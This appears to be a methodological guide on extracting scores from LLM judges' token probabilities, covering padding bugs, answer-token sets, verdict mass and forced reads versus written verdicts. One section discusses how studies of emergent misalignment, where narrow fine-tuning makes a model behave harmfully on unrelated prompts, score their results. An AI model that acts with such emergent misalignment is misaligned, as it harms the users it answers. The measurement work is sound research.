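| Right padding | It | passed | its | last | inspection | *end* | *pad* | *pad* | *pad* | *pad* |
| Left padding | *pad* | *pad* | *pad* | *pad* | It | passed | its | last | inspection | *end* |

A common way to find the position of the last real token is to count the real tokens and subtract one. Here that gives $6 - 1 = 5$. With right padding, position 5 holds the end token. With left padding, it holds "passed", and the end token is at position 9. Since a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, the reward model would score the answer from only "It passed".

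In general, for $n$ real tokens padded on the left to length $L$, the rule gives $n - 1$ when the answer should be $L - 1$. The reading is early by $L - n$, the number of padding tokens. If there are at least as many padding tokens as real ones, the rule selects a padding token. A rule that works for both layouts takes the last position where the attention mask $m$ is 1:

$$t = \max\{i : m_i = 1\}$$

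This gives 5 for the first row and 9 for the second.

The error for an item depends on the other items in its batch. The longest text in a batch has no padding, so the faulty rule reads the correct token. An item scored alone has no padding either, so testing the code on single examples will never reveal the fault.

Hugging Face's Transformers library used this rule until 2026 in its code for running BioGPT, a biomedical language model, as a classifier. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* explains that left padding made the code read an earlier token and return "silently wrong logits and loss". BioGPT was the last model of its type in the library with the old rule, so few evaluators will have met this bug, but it is easy to write the same line in one's own code.

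Always padding on the same side doesn't fix the problem for every model. RewardBench's maintainers switched to left padding to avoid odd behaviour in the Transformers library's classifiers, but left padding broke BioGPT's classifier.

The mistake is harder to spot with probes, which often read many positions in the same text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning of two Qwen3 models into steps of at least 400 tokens and trained probes on a hidden state from each step. They recorded each step's position in the unpadded text, but extracted the hidden states from left-padded batches without shifting the positions to match. Every reading was therefore too early by the amount of padding, up to 512 tokens. Only 51.0% of the readings meant for the final step fell inside it for the smaller model,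 and 51.6% for the larger one.

The probes still seemed to work. One trained to predict whether the final answer was right scored a correct solution above an incorrect one about 81% of the time, and its probabilities were well calibrated. Good accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the readings come from the right position, because neighbouring positions carry much of the same information.

The error is more likely to have affected another finding, that no single probe located the step where the reasoning failed better than a rule that used only the length of the text. Subhnil and colleagues did not re-score this result with corrected positions. They suspect that noisy labels were the bigger problem, partly because an average of five probes beat the length rule in one of two versions. That result shows that the misplaced readings contained some useful information, but not how much the correct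 ones would have added.

Their positions also had a second, smaller error. They had tokenized each step separately, and a tokenizer may split a passage differently when it stands alone. In a sample of 820 readings, this moved the position by a median of three tokens. *BALTO* (2026), which marks false statements in model answers, avoids the problem by finding each passage by its characters in the full text and tokenizing that text again. If the new token IDs match the originals, it reads the positions from the tokenizer's record of which characters belong to which token. If they don't, it decodes the original tokens from the start, adding one at a time, until it reaches the passage.

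Evaluators also need to decide what "position $t$" means. *How Much is Left?* (2026) defines the hidden state at $t$ as the state after the model has read token $t$, and its published code tests this convention. The logits computed from that state give the probabilities for token $t + 1$. If the verdict "Yes" is at position 80 in a saved transcript, the probabilities that produced it are at position 79.

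### Compare one item alone and in a padded batch

An assertion on the token ID confirms that the program reads the intended token, but not that the model computed that token's hidden state correctly. The evaluator has to run the judge to check that.

The simplest test is to score a batch of identical items and check that the scores match. RewardBench's maintainers passed five copies of one text to a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, and got scores from −2.74 to −1.98. Another reward model gave every copy −1.1133. Interconnects attributes the failure to the DeBERTa code's lack of support for batches, which produced no warning. This test can't reveal a fault in how the software handles padding, because identical copies have the same length.

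A bug report on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, shows why padding needs its own test. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh gave the 12-billion-parameter model a 282-token prompt with an image and a question about its colours, then repeated it with thirteen different amounts of left padding, between 1 and 64 tokens. At twelve of these lengths, the largest change in any next-token logit from the unpadded prompt was between 0.4 and 0.7, which is ordinary rounding error. With seven padding tokens it was 40.2, and the most likely next token changed from "I" or "The" to a marker for audio.

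The script had already confirmed that the padded prompt ended in the same tokens as the original, so an assertion on token IDs would have passed. The written replies didn't look broken either. The model listed coloured rectangles instead of answering in a sentence, which a user could easily attribute to random sampling.

atbolsh later traced the fault to prompts whose padded length is one more than a multiple of 32, such as $289 = 9 \times 32 + 1$. Google replied that it could reproduce the issue and had escalated it to an internal team, and the thread ends there without a cause or a fix. The fault is therefore confirmed but unexplained. Text-only prompts showed no problem at any length that atbolsh tried, so it would affect a judge of screenshots but not the judge of the car dealer's chatbot.

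One padded comparison would probably have missed this. Trying 32 consecutive padding lengths costs little more and covers every remainder after division by 32.

Padding makes little difference to the score when it is handled correctly. In Huang and colleagues' largest reward model, left and right padding gave rewards that differed by 0.0005 on average. Positive and negative differences can cancel in an average, so the largest difference is also worth reporting.

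The evaluator should set the tolerance on the score itself. A change of 0.5 in the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" moves P(Yes) from 0.50 to 0.62, but only from 0.990 to 0.994. Rounding error of that size can reverse a close verdict but is harmless when the judge is confident. If many items lie near the threshold, running the model at higher numerical precision will reduce the error, though Interconnects found that some remains.

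### Keep the template the same throughout

An evaluator who compares a small judge with a larger one from the same family should render the same conversation with each model's own tokenizer and compare the token IDs. *DUET* gives a single template for the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3, but developers can change a template between sizes or releases, and that change could look like an effect of model size.

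Matching settings aren't enough to confirm which end token a model favors. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) reports that the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 3 list the same two end tokens in their settings, but split the probability of stopping differently between those tokens.

The template can also change between two stages of one project, for instance if the code that collected a probe's training data differs slightly from the code that applies the probe. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict check for this. Poolside trains coding models over many turns and passes token IDs directly from one turn to the next, so the training text could drift from what the template produces in the released product. After every turn, the software renders the whole conversation with the product's template, inserts the model's own output unchanged, and asserts that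 the result exactly matches the decoded training text. Poolside warns that a missing line break or trailing space can noticeably harm performance, but gives no figures.

Identical strings can have different token IDs because a tokenizer can often split a text in more than one way. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) tests a faster tokenizer and compares its full sequence of IDs with a reference tokenizer's for every input measured. The comparison leaves out templates, truncation and padding, so a judge can still receive the wrong prompt even if the tokenizer passes. An evaluator needs to compare the IDs of the final input, after all these steps.

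Experiments that compare two versions of a text need the tokens to line up as well. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) accepts a pair of sentences only if every word starts at the same token position in both, since equal total length doesn't guarantee this. It stores the token IDs and word boundaries, then checks them again just before the experiment. An evaluator can also save the position and ID of the readout token with each score, and use them to identify the affected scores if a bug like BioGPT's turns up later.

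## Confirm that the answer tokens capture the judge's answer

Even at the right position, the score depends on which next tokens the program counts as answers. The judge of the car dealer's chatbot can begin the same verdict with different tokens, and a program that counts only the exact tokens "Yes" and "No" leaves out the others.

### Why one answer has several tokens

Many tokenizers store a common word twice, once with a space in front and once without, so that each space doesn't need its own token. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1's vocabulary, where "culture" has the ID 70905 and " culture" has the ID 7829. Capitalization adds more versions, so "Yes", " Yes", "yes" and "YES" may each have their own probability.

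Chat models often put verdicts in bold, which they mark with asterisks, and a tokenizer will usually split "\*\*Yes" into "\*\*" and "Yes". The judge's first token is then "\*\*" whether the verdict is Yes or No, so it can't go in the set of Yes tokens or the set of No tokens. The same applies to an opening quotation mark or a line break. If such a token has much of the probability, the evaluator can use the prompt to tell the judge not to format its answer, or add the token to the end of the prompt as if the judge had already written it, and read the next position.

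### Build the set from a pilot sample

An evaluator can easily count too many tokens. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary that a naive rule would accept as the beginning of "No", including " not" and " November". But a short list written from memory misses any tokens the evaluator didn't think of.

A pilot sample avoids both. The evaluator runs the judge on perhaps 200 items with the final prompt and template, including some that should get a Yes and some that should get a No, and saves the 20 most likely tokens at the readout position. The evaluator then ranks the tokens by their average probability over the items, which usually gives a short list, and sorts every token above some small share, say 0.1%, into Yes, No or neither. If a token's meaning isn't obvious, reading a few replies that begin with it should make it clear. The token IDs then stay fixed for the real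 run, and a new model, template or question needs a new pilot.

The probabilities of the tokens within a set have to be added up. *ReGround* (2026), which uses judges to decide whether a passage helps to address a reviewer's comment, strips the spaces from tokens so that "A" and " A" match. Code that does this can easily overwrite the first version's probability with the second's instead of adding them, which silently discards part of the answer's probability.

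The choice of rule hardly mattered for Gulati and Wunder's judges. In the worst of six comparisons, a correct solution outranked a wrong one 69.56% of the time under prefix matching and 69.46% under exact matching. The judges' verdict tokens were nearly always at the top of the distribution, which left little probability for " November". But this statistic depends only on the ranking, so a rule that lowered every score by 0.1 would leave it unchanged and still push some items below a threshold of 0.5.

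In another check, which takes almost no work, they recomputed P(Yes) from the saved distributions and compared it with the value stored when the judge ran. This revealed an outdated file of distributions that had passed every check on settings and software versions.

### Report the verdict mass beside every score

Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, and the other 0.96 lies elsewhere. The renormalized score is

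$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.01} = 0.75$$

and the chatbot's answer goes into the results as probably deceptive. The *verdict mass*, the share of probability on all verdict tokens together, is only 0.04.

The correct score depends on which tokens received the other 0.96 of the probability. If " No" with a leading space received 0.90 of it, the evaluator's set of answer tokens was incomplete, and the corrected score is $0.03 / 0.94 \approx 0.03$. If "\*\*" received it, the verdict comes one token later. If "The" received it, the judge is about to write a sentence, and the probabilities at this position don't show how that sentence will end.

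The verdict mass also limits how wrong the score can be. Call the mass $m$ and the renormalized score $r$. The judge begins with Yes with probability $rm$. Assume that it sticks to a verdict once it has written one. If every other opening eventually led to No, the judge would conclude Yes with probability $rm$, and if every other opening led to Yes, with probability $rm + (1 - m)$. So

$$rm \;\le\; P(\text{judge concludes Yes}) \;\le\; rm + (1 - m)$$

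In the example, this range runs from 0.03 to 0.99, so the score of 0.75 is almost uninformative. With a verdict mass of 0.98, the same score would have a range of 0.735 to 0.755.

Every renormalized score therefore needs its verdict mass in the next column. An average over the dataset isn't enough, because an average of 0.90 is compatible with a tenth of the items having no verdict mass at all. The median, the lowest 5% and the share of items below a cut-off are more informative, and the evaluator should give them separately for each group being compared. If the judge hesitates more over deceptive answers than honest ones, part of the difference in scores may come from renormalizing. (The compliance rate is a different statistic, because a token with a probability of 0.3 can still be the most likely one.)

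### The 0 to 100 judge in research on emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. Most studies measure it with a judge, often GPT-4o, that rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. A common score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each.

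*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes its code for this. The function keeps the returned tokens that Python can convert to an integer, adds up their probabilities, and sums the integers weighted by those probabilities. If the total probability is less than 0.25, it returns no score, and a comment in the code gives the reason as "a refusal / something else went wrong". Otherwise it divides the weighted sum by the total probability. Python ignores surrounding spaces when converting text to an integer, so "85" and " 85" both count.

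This cut-off catches the worst cases, but it is low. Suppose the number tokens hold 0.30 of the probability and average 90. The function returns 90, but the average over all the judge's possible answers could be anywhere from 27 to 97, depending on which scores the other 0.70 would have led to.

The formula in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves out the division. This makes no difference in the paper's worked example, where 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" gives 34 either way, but in the case above the formula gives 27. Several of these studies count any score below 30 as misaligned, so an answer would be counted as misaligned even though the judge leaned towards 90, because the judge might have written something else.

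The most careful version of this check is in EMERGE, a benchmark from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Its prompts let the judge answer with a number or, for most questions, the word REFUSAL. The benchmark adds the probability of the refusal token to that of the numbers and calls the total the decisive mass. It excludes responses with a decisive mass below 0.25 from the main analysis and reports them separately. For the rest, it records a refusal if the refusal token is more probable than all the numbers combined, and a score otherwise.

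Domingues and colleagues also tested responses where most of the probability wasn't on numbers but a score could still be read. They compared candidate judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.74 overall but 0.22 on these responses, and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.62 and 0.32. The lower figures are rough because they come from only about 20 responses, but every candidate did worse on responses of this kind. Such responses weren't rare. The earlier run that supplied the sample had 20,935 of them among about 252,000 responses, and only 1,433 had no usable score. A cut-off of 0.25 therefore lets through many scores that shouldn't be trusted much. I expect most evaluators would do better with a cut-off nearer 0.9 and reading the excluded items by hand.

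Studies also score refusals differently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives them a score of 100, while *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes them. If 40 of 100 coherent responses are refusals and 5 are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 5% under the first rule and 8.3% under the second. Only the second exceeds the 6% threshold above which *Trait-space Monitoring* calls a model "dangerous".

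### The space after "Answer:"

Prompts for multiple-choice tests often end with "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters. The evaluator can put a space after the colon and read "D", or omit the space and read " D". In Llama 3.1 these are different tokens, 35 and 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect of this choice on 15 open models, from GPT-Neo 2.7B to Qwen 2.5 72B. The main test was MMLU, with 14,042 questions from 57 fields, and the other five were ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and TruthfulQA.

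On MMLU, all 15 models did better with the space inside the answer token. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points and were statistically significant for 13 models. Here are four of them:

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
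| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct is the best of the 15 models with the plain letter, but Qwen 2.5 72B overtakes it when the space is included. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence. Including the space reduced this error for most models, but not for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

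The largest gain on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The text of *Mind the Gap* reports this gain on HellaSwag, but its results table shows a rise of that size on TruthfulQA, from 63.3 to 75.0.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was larger than that of shuffling the options, and it persisted when the prompt included five worked examples and when other languages were used, five in all. When the model reasoned first, accuracy rose by only half a point, which wasn't significant.

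*Mind the Gap* recommends reading the letter together with the space before it, as the single token " D". The plain letter "D" did worse, even though the same token appears in the list of options ("D. Oxide"). The likely reason is that a tokenizer given the whole string "Answer: D" produces " D" at the end, so a prompt that stops after the space forces a split that is rare in the model's training data.

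Similar differences caused a public dispute in 2023 over an MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA that others couldn't reproduce. Analytics India Magazine reported that LLaMA's developers had used two different implementations of the test. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that scored the same questions: EleutherAI's harness, Stanford's HELM and the original code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) found that developers' non-standard prompts still made scores hard to compare, so HELM standardized its prompts and published every prompt and prediction. Hugging Face now maintains an evaluation suite called Lighteval, which, according to *Mind the Gap*, handles the space differently from one dataset to the next. An evaluator who uses a harness therefore still has to print the tokens for each task.

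*Mind the Gap* tested questions with an answer key, so it can't show that a space makes P(Yes) a better measure of deception. Its method still applies to judges, which is to attach the answer to the prompt, tokenize the whole text and see which token the answer becomes. This will usually be " Yes" after "Verdict:" and "Yes" directly after a template's final line break. Counting both versions includes any probability assigned to the other one, but it doesn't undo the effect of a stray space in the prompt, because the judge has then processed a different text.

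In experiments closer to judging, Hamilton and Mimno had eight models rate the similarity of texts, spot duplicate questions and detect toxic messages, using software that restricted the models to certain answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a different rating from 1 to 5 for the similarity of "train" and "underground" when the permitted digits had a space in front. Leading spaces brought the ratings closer to human labels for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but not for Phi. When the reply started with a line break, the space no longer made a reliable difference.

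### Ratings that split into digits

A rating from 1 to 5 is a single digit, but a rating of 85 may be one token or two. Among the judges that Domingues and colleagues considered, the Llama and GPT models have single tokens for numbers up to 100, while the Qwen and Gemma models split the multi-digit ones into digits.

A first-token readout fails badly on the second kind. If the judge is certain to write "85", the first token is "8", and the expected score is 8. If it is certain to write "100", the first token is "1", so the best possible answer scores 1. The verdict mass is 1.00 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the error. The error is visible in the pilot sample, where the list of tokens contains only single digits.

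One remedy is to ask for a rating from 0 to 9. Domingues and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 70B on both scales and found that its verdicts of misaligned or not differed on only 3.1% of responses. Agreement with human labels was about the same (a kappa of 0.75 on the short scale and 0.74 on the long one), although the judge became worse at detecting refusals, with kappa falling from 0.75 to 0.56. The alternative is to keep the long scale and multiply the probabilities of successive digits:

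$$P(85) = P(\text{"8"}) \times P(\text{"5"} \mid \text{"8"})$$

This takes about ten more passes through the network, one after each first digit from 1 to 9 and one after "10" to distinguish 10 from 100.

Llama 3.1 8B's tokenizer always keeps the space before a digit as a separate token, so most of the probability directly after "Score:" could be on a bare space rather than a digit. The separate space token is also why the model scored exactly 62.21% in both of *Mind the Gap*'s conditions when the options were numbered.

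### Probabilities that the service doesn't return

Commercial services return only the most likely tokens, but this may not matter for Yes-or-No questions. When Gulati and Wunder kept only the top 20 tokens, the frequency with which correct solutions outranked wrong ones changed by less than 0.0001. The limit is more likely to affect a scale with 101 ratings, and the lists are getting shorter. Domingues and colleagues report that the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 models return at most five tokens, the original GPT-5 models return none, and GPT-6 Astra rejects the request. They therefore excluded all of these models as judges, regardless of accuracy.

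Suppose a judge's five most likely ratings are these:

| Rating | 85 | 90 | 80 | 75 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The rating tokens included in the score hold 0.83 of the probability, and renormalizing over them gives a score of 85.1. If the missing 0.17 lies on ratings that average 30, the true expected score is 75.7. Leaving out the less likely ratings pulls the score towards the most likely ones, most strongly when the judge's probability is spread across different ratings.

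Other evaluators assign a small probability to missing ratings. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges of images and text, reads the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 from Gemini 2.5 Flash and assigns $10^{-5}$ to any rating that isn't among the 20 tokens returned. This filler barely changes the expected score when the returned ratings hold nearly all the probability, but it can change the score substantially when they hold very little. If "5" has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four ratings get the filler, the renormalized score is 4.3 instead of 5. If the service returns none of the ratings, the five equal fillers average to 3, which looks like a moderate verdict.

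*VLM Judges* uses the logarithms of these probabilities as inputs to a further model, where the filler matters more. A missing token can't be more likely than the last one returned. In the ChatGPT distribution described earlier, the fifth token had a probability below one in ten million, so a filler of $10^{-5}$ would overstate the probability of any missing rating at least a hundredfold. It is safer to treat the unreturned probability as unknown and compute the score twice, first assigning all of that probability to the lowest rating and then assigning it all to the highest. For the five ratings above, this gives a range of 70.6 to 87.6.

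Evaluators can also make missing tokens appear by raising their logits. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) compared groups of tokens meaning "true" and "false", and used the logit bias setting to add 100 to the logit of each candidate in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding the same amount to every candidate leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^{100}$ cancels in the division. But if the service reports probabilities after applying the bias, the candidates hold practically all of the probability on every item, so the evaluator can't tell whether the judge would have answered at all. The evaluator has to measure the verdict mass in a separate call without the bias.

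## Compare the forced read with what the judge writes

When the verdict mass is low, the probabilities at the readout position are compatible with almost any verdict. The evaluator can let the judge write its response to see which verdict it reaches. Doing this for every item would use up the compute saved by reading one position, but a few hundred items are enough to estimate how often the forced read and the written verdict differ.

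### Run both readouts on the same items

One run can supply both readouts if the software saves the logits at the first position of the reply and then generates the rest of the reply, including the verdict. At temperature 0, the first token of the reply should be the one with the highest saved logit. If it isn't, the software is probably reading the wrong position or using a different template.

Suppose the evaluator of the car dealer's chatbot tries this on 200 conversations and sorts them by whether the judge's most likely first token was "Yes" or "No" (the numbers are invented):

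| Most likely first token | Readouts agree | Forced Yes, written No | Forced No, written Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict token (150) | 147 | 2 | 1 |
| Something else (50) | 30 | 18 | 2 |

The compliance rate is 75%. The forced read and the written verdict differ on 23 conversations (11.5%), mostly among the 50 where the judge was about to write something else. In 20 of the 23, the forced read is Yes and the written verdict is No, so the share of deceptive answers is 8.5 percentage points higher under the forced read. The direction of the differences needs reporting along with their rate, because the same 23 differences, split evenly, would hardly have changed the share.

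The program that extracts the written verdict needs checking too. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that searching replies for an option letter identified the answer only 55% of the time, while a classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labelled replies was right 99% of the time. Replies with no verdict, such as refusals, should have their own column, because dropping them removes items on which the forced read is most likely to mislead.

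Written verdicts also vary from run to run. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four commercial judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10%, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator can measure this variation by collecting the written verdicts twice. If the two sets differ on 5% of items, then a 5% disagreement between the forced read and the written verdicts is no evidence against the forced read.

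A quick look at the first few replies can reveal that a judge splits its ratings into digits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this check caught the problem in a Qwen2.5 72B judge before any scoring. Otherwise, the study's coherence filter would have rejected every response without an error message.

### What the forced read returns when the judge doesn't commit

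Villuri and colleagues made this comparison with five open judges: Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini. Each judge picked the better of two responses in pairs from JudgeBench (620 pairs, mostly on technical questions) and LLMBar (419 pairs on following short instructions). The prompt ended by asking for exactly one character, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's optional thinking mode. For the written verdict, they allowed 500 tokens and looked for an explicit decision such as "the answer is X", because judges mention both responses' letters while they reason.

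They showed every pair in both orders. A verdict *flips* if the judge prefers a different response after the swap. The share of verdicts that flip is a common measure of *position bias*, the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt.

Compliance, the share of pairs for which a judge began its response with a verdict token in both orders, ranged from 0.506 to 1.000. Qwen3 8B had both the lowest rate, on JudgeBench, and the highest, on LLMBar, with the same prompt. Replacing the verdict tokens X and Y with 1 and 2 raised its JudgeBench rate to 0.676. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size, as the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models had rates of 0.663, 0.885 and 0.506.

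Llama 3.1 8B complied on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs. On a multiple-choice test, the same model began with a valid letter only 9.5% of the time (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025, *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*). An evaluator therefore has to measure compliance for the exact model, prompt and task rather than rely on a rate from another study.

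On JudgeBench, the five Qwen3 judges yielded 924 non-compliant pairs with a written verdict in both orders. The forced read flipped on 829 of these pairs (89.7%) and the written verdict on 439 (47.5%), a difference of 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval 36.5 to 46.7). Exactly one of the two readouts flipped on 420 pairs, and on 405 of those it was the forced read.

The 42-point figure covers only non-compliant pairs. Villuri and colleagues compared a judge's flip rate on a whole benchmark under the forced read and under a mixed readout. The mixed readout uses the written verdict for presentations where the judge doesn't lead with a verdict token, and the forced read for the rest. The largest gap was 22 points, for Qwen3 8B with the tokens X and Y, which flipped on 73.1% of pairs under the forced read and 51.1% under the mixed readout.

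The smaller number follows from the larger effect on part of the data. Of the 620 pairs, 50.6%, or 314, were compliant. Villuri and colleagues analysed 614 pairs, and all the excluded ones were non-compliant, which leaves $614 - 314 = 300$ non-compliant pairs. A gap of 0.220 over 614 pairs is 135 extra flips. Since the two readouts are identical on compliant pairs, all 135 must come from the 300:

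$$\frac{135}{300} = 0.45, \qquad \frac{300}{614} \times 0.45 \approx 0.22$$

The same arithmetic works for the other four combinations:

| Judge and verdict tokens | Compliance rate | Gap, all pairs | Non-compliant pairs | Extra flips | Gap, non-compliant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, X/Y | 0.506 | 0.220 | 300 | 135 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B, A/B | 0.661 | 0.147 | 204 | 90 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 8B, 1/2 | 0.676 | 0.123 | 193 | 75 | 0.39 |
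| Qwen3 1.7B, X/Y | 0.663 | 0.088 | 156 | 50 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 4B, X/Y | 0.885 | 0.065 | 71 | 40 | 0.56 |

The pairs add up to 924 and the extra flips to 390, which is $829 - 439$. The effect on non-compliant pairs is large in every row. It is largest for Qwen3 4B, which still has the smallest overall gap because it had the fewest non-compliant pairs.

A judge's preference flips when it chooses the same slot before and after the two responses trade places. On 827 of the 829 pairs that flipped, the forced read favored the first slot both times. So when a judge isn't about to answer, comparing the two verdict tokens mostly shows which response came first. The written verdicts named the same slot twice on 47.5% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected from a judge that picks at random each time.

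It is less clear that the forced read is biased toward the first slot itself. If the first response is always labelled X, as is usual, a bias toward the token "X" produces the same flips as a bias toward the first slot. Swapping the labels separately from the responses would distinguish the two.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that position-bias figures from forced reads are upper bounds. Their evidence comes from one family of small models. Phi-3.5 mini had 18 non-compliant pairs and Llama 3.1 8B had one, too few to analyse, so we don't know whether their forced reads would also lock to a slot. The researchers found no published position-bias figure obtained with a forced read. They also tested whether the choice of readout changes which judge looks most biased, and got no stable answer.

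*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides some related evidence from ten larger Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang asked the models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. He varied the order of the answer options and used sampled answers instead of logits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a yes-no bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A pull towards the word "no" contributed −0.70, and a pull towards the option printed last contributed −0.21.

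The models wrote these answers, so a one-word written verdict can be as biased as a forced read, and the two may agree because they share the bias. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which a second model then classified. Those decisions correlated well with the models' graded ratings of the same actions (median 0.87). The judge in the paired test should therefore have room to state its verdict in a sentence or more.

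### Why accuracy barely moved

The forced read changed flip rates by up to 22 points, but in seven of Villuri and colleagues' ten conditions it changed the judges' accuracy by less than one point. The largest change in accuracy was 6.7 points.

Suppose a judge can't tell which response is better in any of 100 pairs, and sees each pair in both orders, for 200 presentations. If it picks at random each time, it will be right about 100 times and flip on about 50 pairs. If it always picks the response shown first, it will be right exactly 100 times, because the better response comes first in one of the two orders, and it will flip on all 100 pairs. Accuracy is about 50% either way. Villuri and colleagues' judges were in roughly this situation, since both readouts were near chance on the non-compliant pairs.

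Counting a pair as correct only when the judge is right in both orders would have revealed the difference. By that measure, the coin-tossing judge gets about 25 pairs right and the slot-locked judge gets none. The slot-locked judge's errors cancel only if the evaluator uses both orders. When one model's responses always come first, slot locking raises that model's win rate.

Forced reads can lower accuracy much more when the model does know the answer. In Cappelletti and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B never began its reply with an option letter, because it opened with "The", as in "The correct answer is". Its forced reads were right on 33.9% of the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice test described earlier. When the researchers wrote the start of the reply so that a letter came next, accuracy rose to 72.1%. Villuri and colleagues' results therefore don't show that forced reads are safe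 for people who only need accurate verdicts.

### Opening with one letter and concluding the other

The limits on P(Yes) in the previous section assumed that a judge sticks to a verdict once it has written one. Some judges don't. Villuri and colleagues took 300 compliant pairs for each of four judges and compared the first token with the verdict at the end of the reply:

| Judge | Replies with a readable verdict | Different from first token | Share |
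|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 271 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 257 | 14 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 285 | 8 | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 0 | 0.0% |

In these replies, the judge opened with "X", explained its reasons, and then wrote that Response Y was better. The verdict mass may be close to 1 on such pairs, so you can't detect the reversal from it or from the compliance rate. Phi-3.5 mini began its reply with a verdict token on 97.1% of pairs and still had the second-highest rate of reversals. Llama 3.1 8B had zero reversals out of 300, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

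This second failure also affects the flip rates above, because the mixed readout uses the first token on compliant pairs. For Qwen3 4B, 5.5% of the 549 compliant pairs is about 30 pairs, not much less than the 40 extra flips that produce its overall gap. Using written verdicts for every pair could noticeably widen or narrow this judge's gap.

A related error can occur when a verdict token is also a word. Cappelletti and colleagues call this misinterpretation and give the example "A possible answer could be C". A program that reads only the first token would count that reply as compliant and record the verdict A. Using letters that aren't also words avoids the problem. Otherwise, the evaluator can look at the second token, since "A" followed by a full stop or the end of the reply is much more likely to be a verdict than "A" followed by a noun.

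### Earlier results from surveys and multiple-choice tests

Two years before Villuri and colleagues' study, Wang and colleagues compared the answer read from the first token with the written answer in six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They used 414 opinion survey questions, each with its options shuffled into ten orders. The two answers differed up to 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

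Refusals caused a good part of the mismatch. The models often declined to give an opinion, but the forced read still assigned them one. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B refused every question about moral scenarios, and the first-token scores did not show this. A judge of deceptive or harmful text may refuse for similar reasons, so the prompt should offer refusal as an answer, or the evaluator should at least count refusals among the written replies.

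Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most models, but adding an example of the desired format often made it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. An evaluator who adds a sample verdict to get the judge to follow the format could therefore bias the forced read towards that verdict.

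The MMLU results provide another reason to compare readouts item by item:

| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Mixtral's two accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, although the readouts disagree on one question in eleven. The written answers were also more consistent than the forced reads across the ten orders of options for every model except Mixtral. Part of that consistency may come from refusals, which can stay the same whatever the order.

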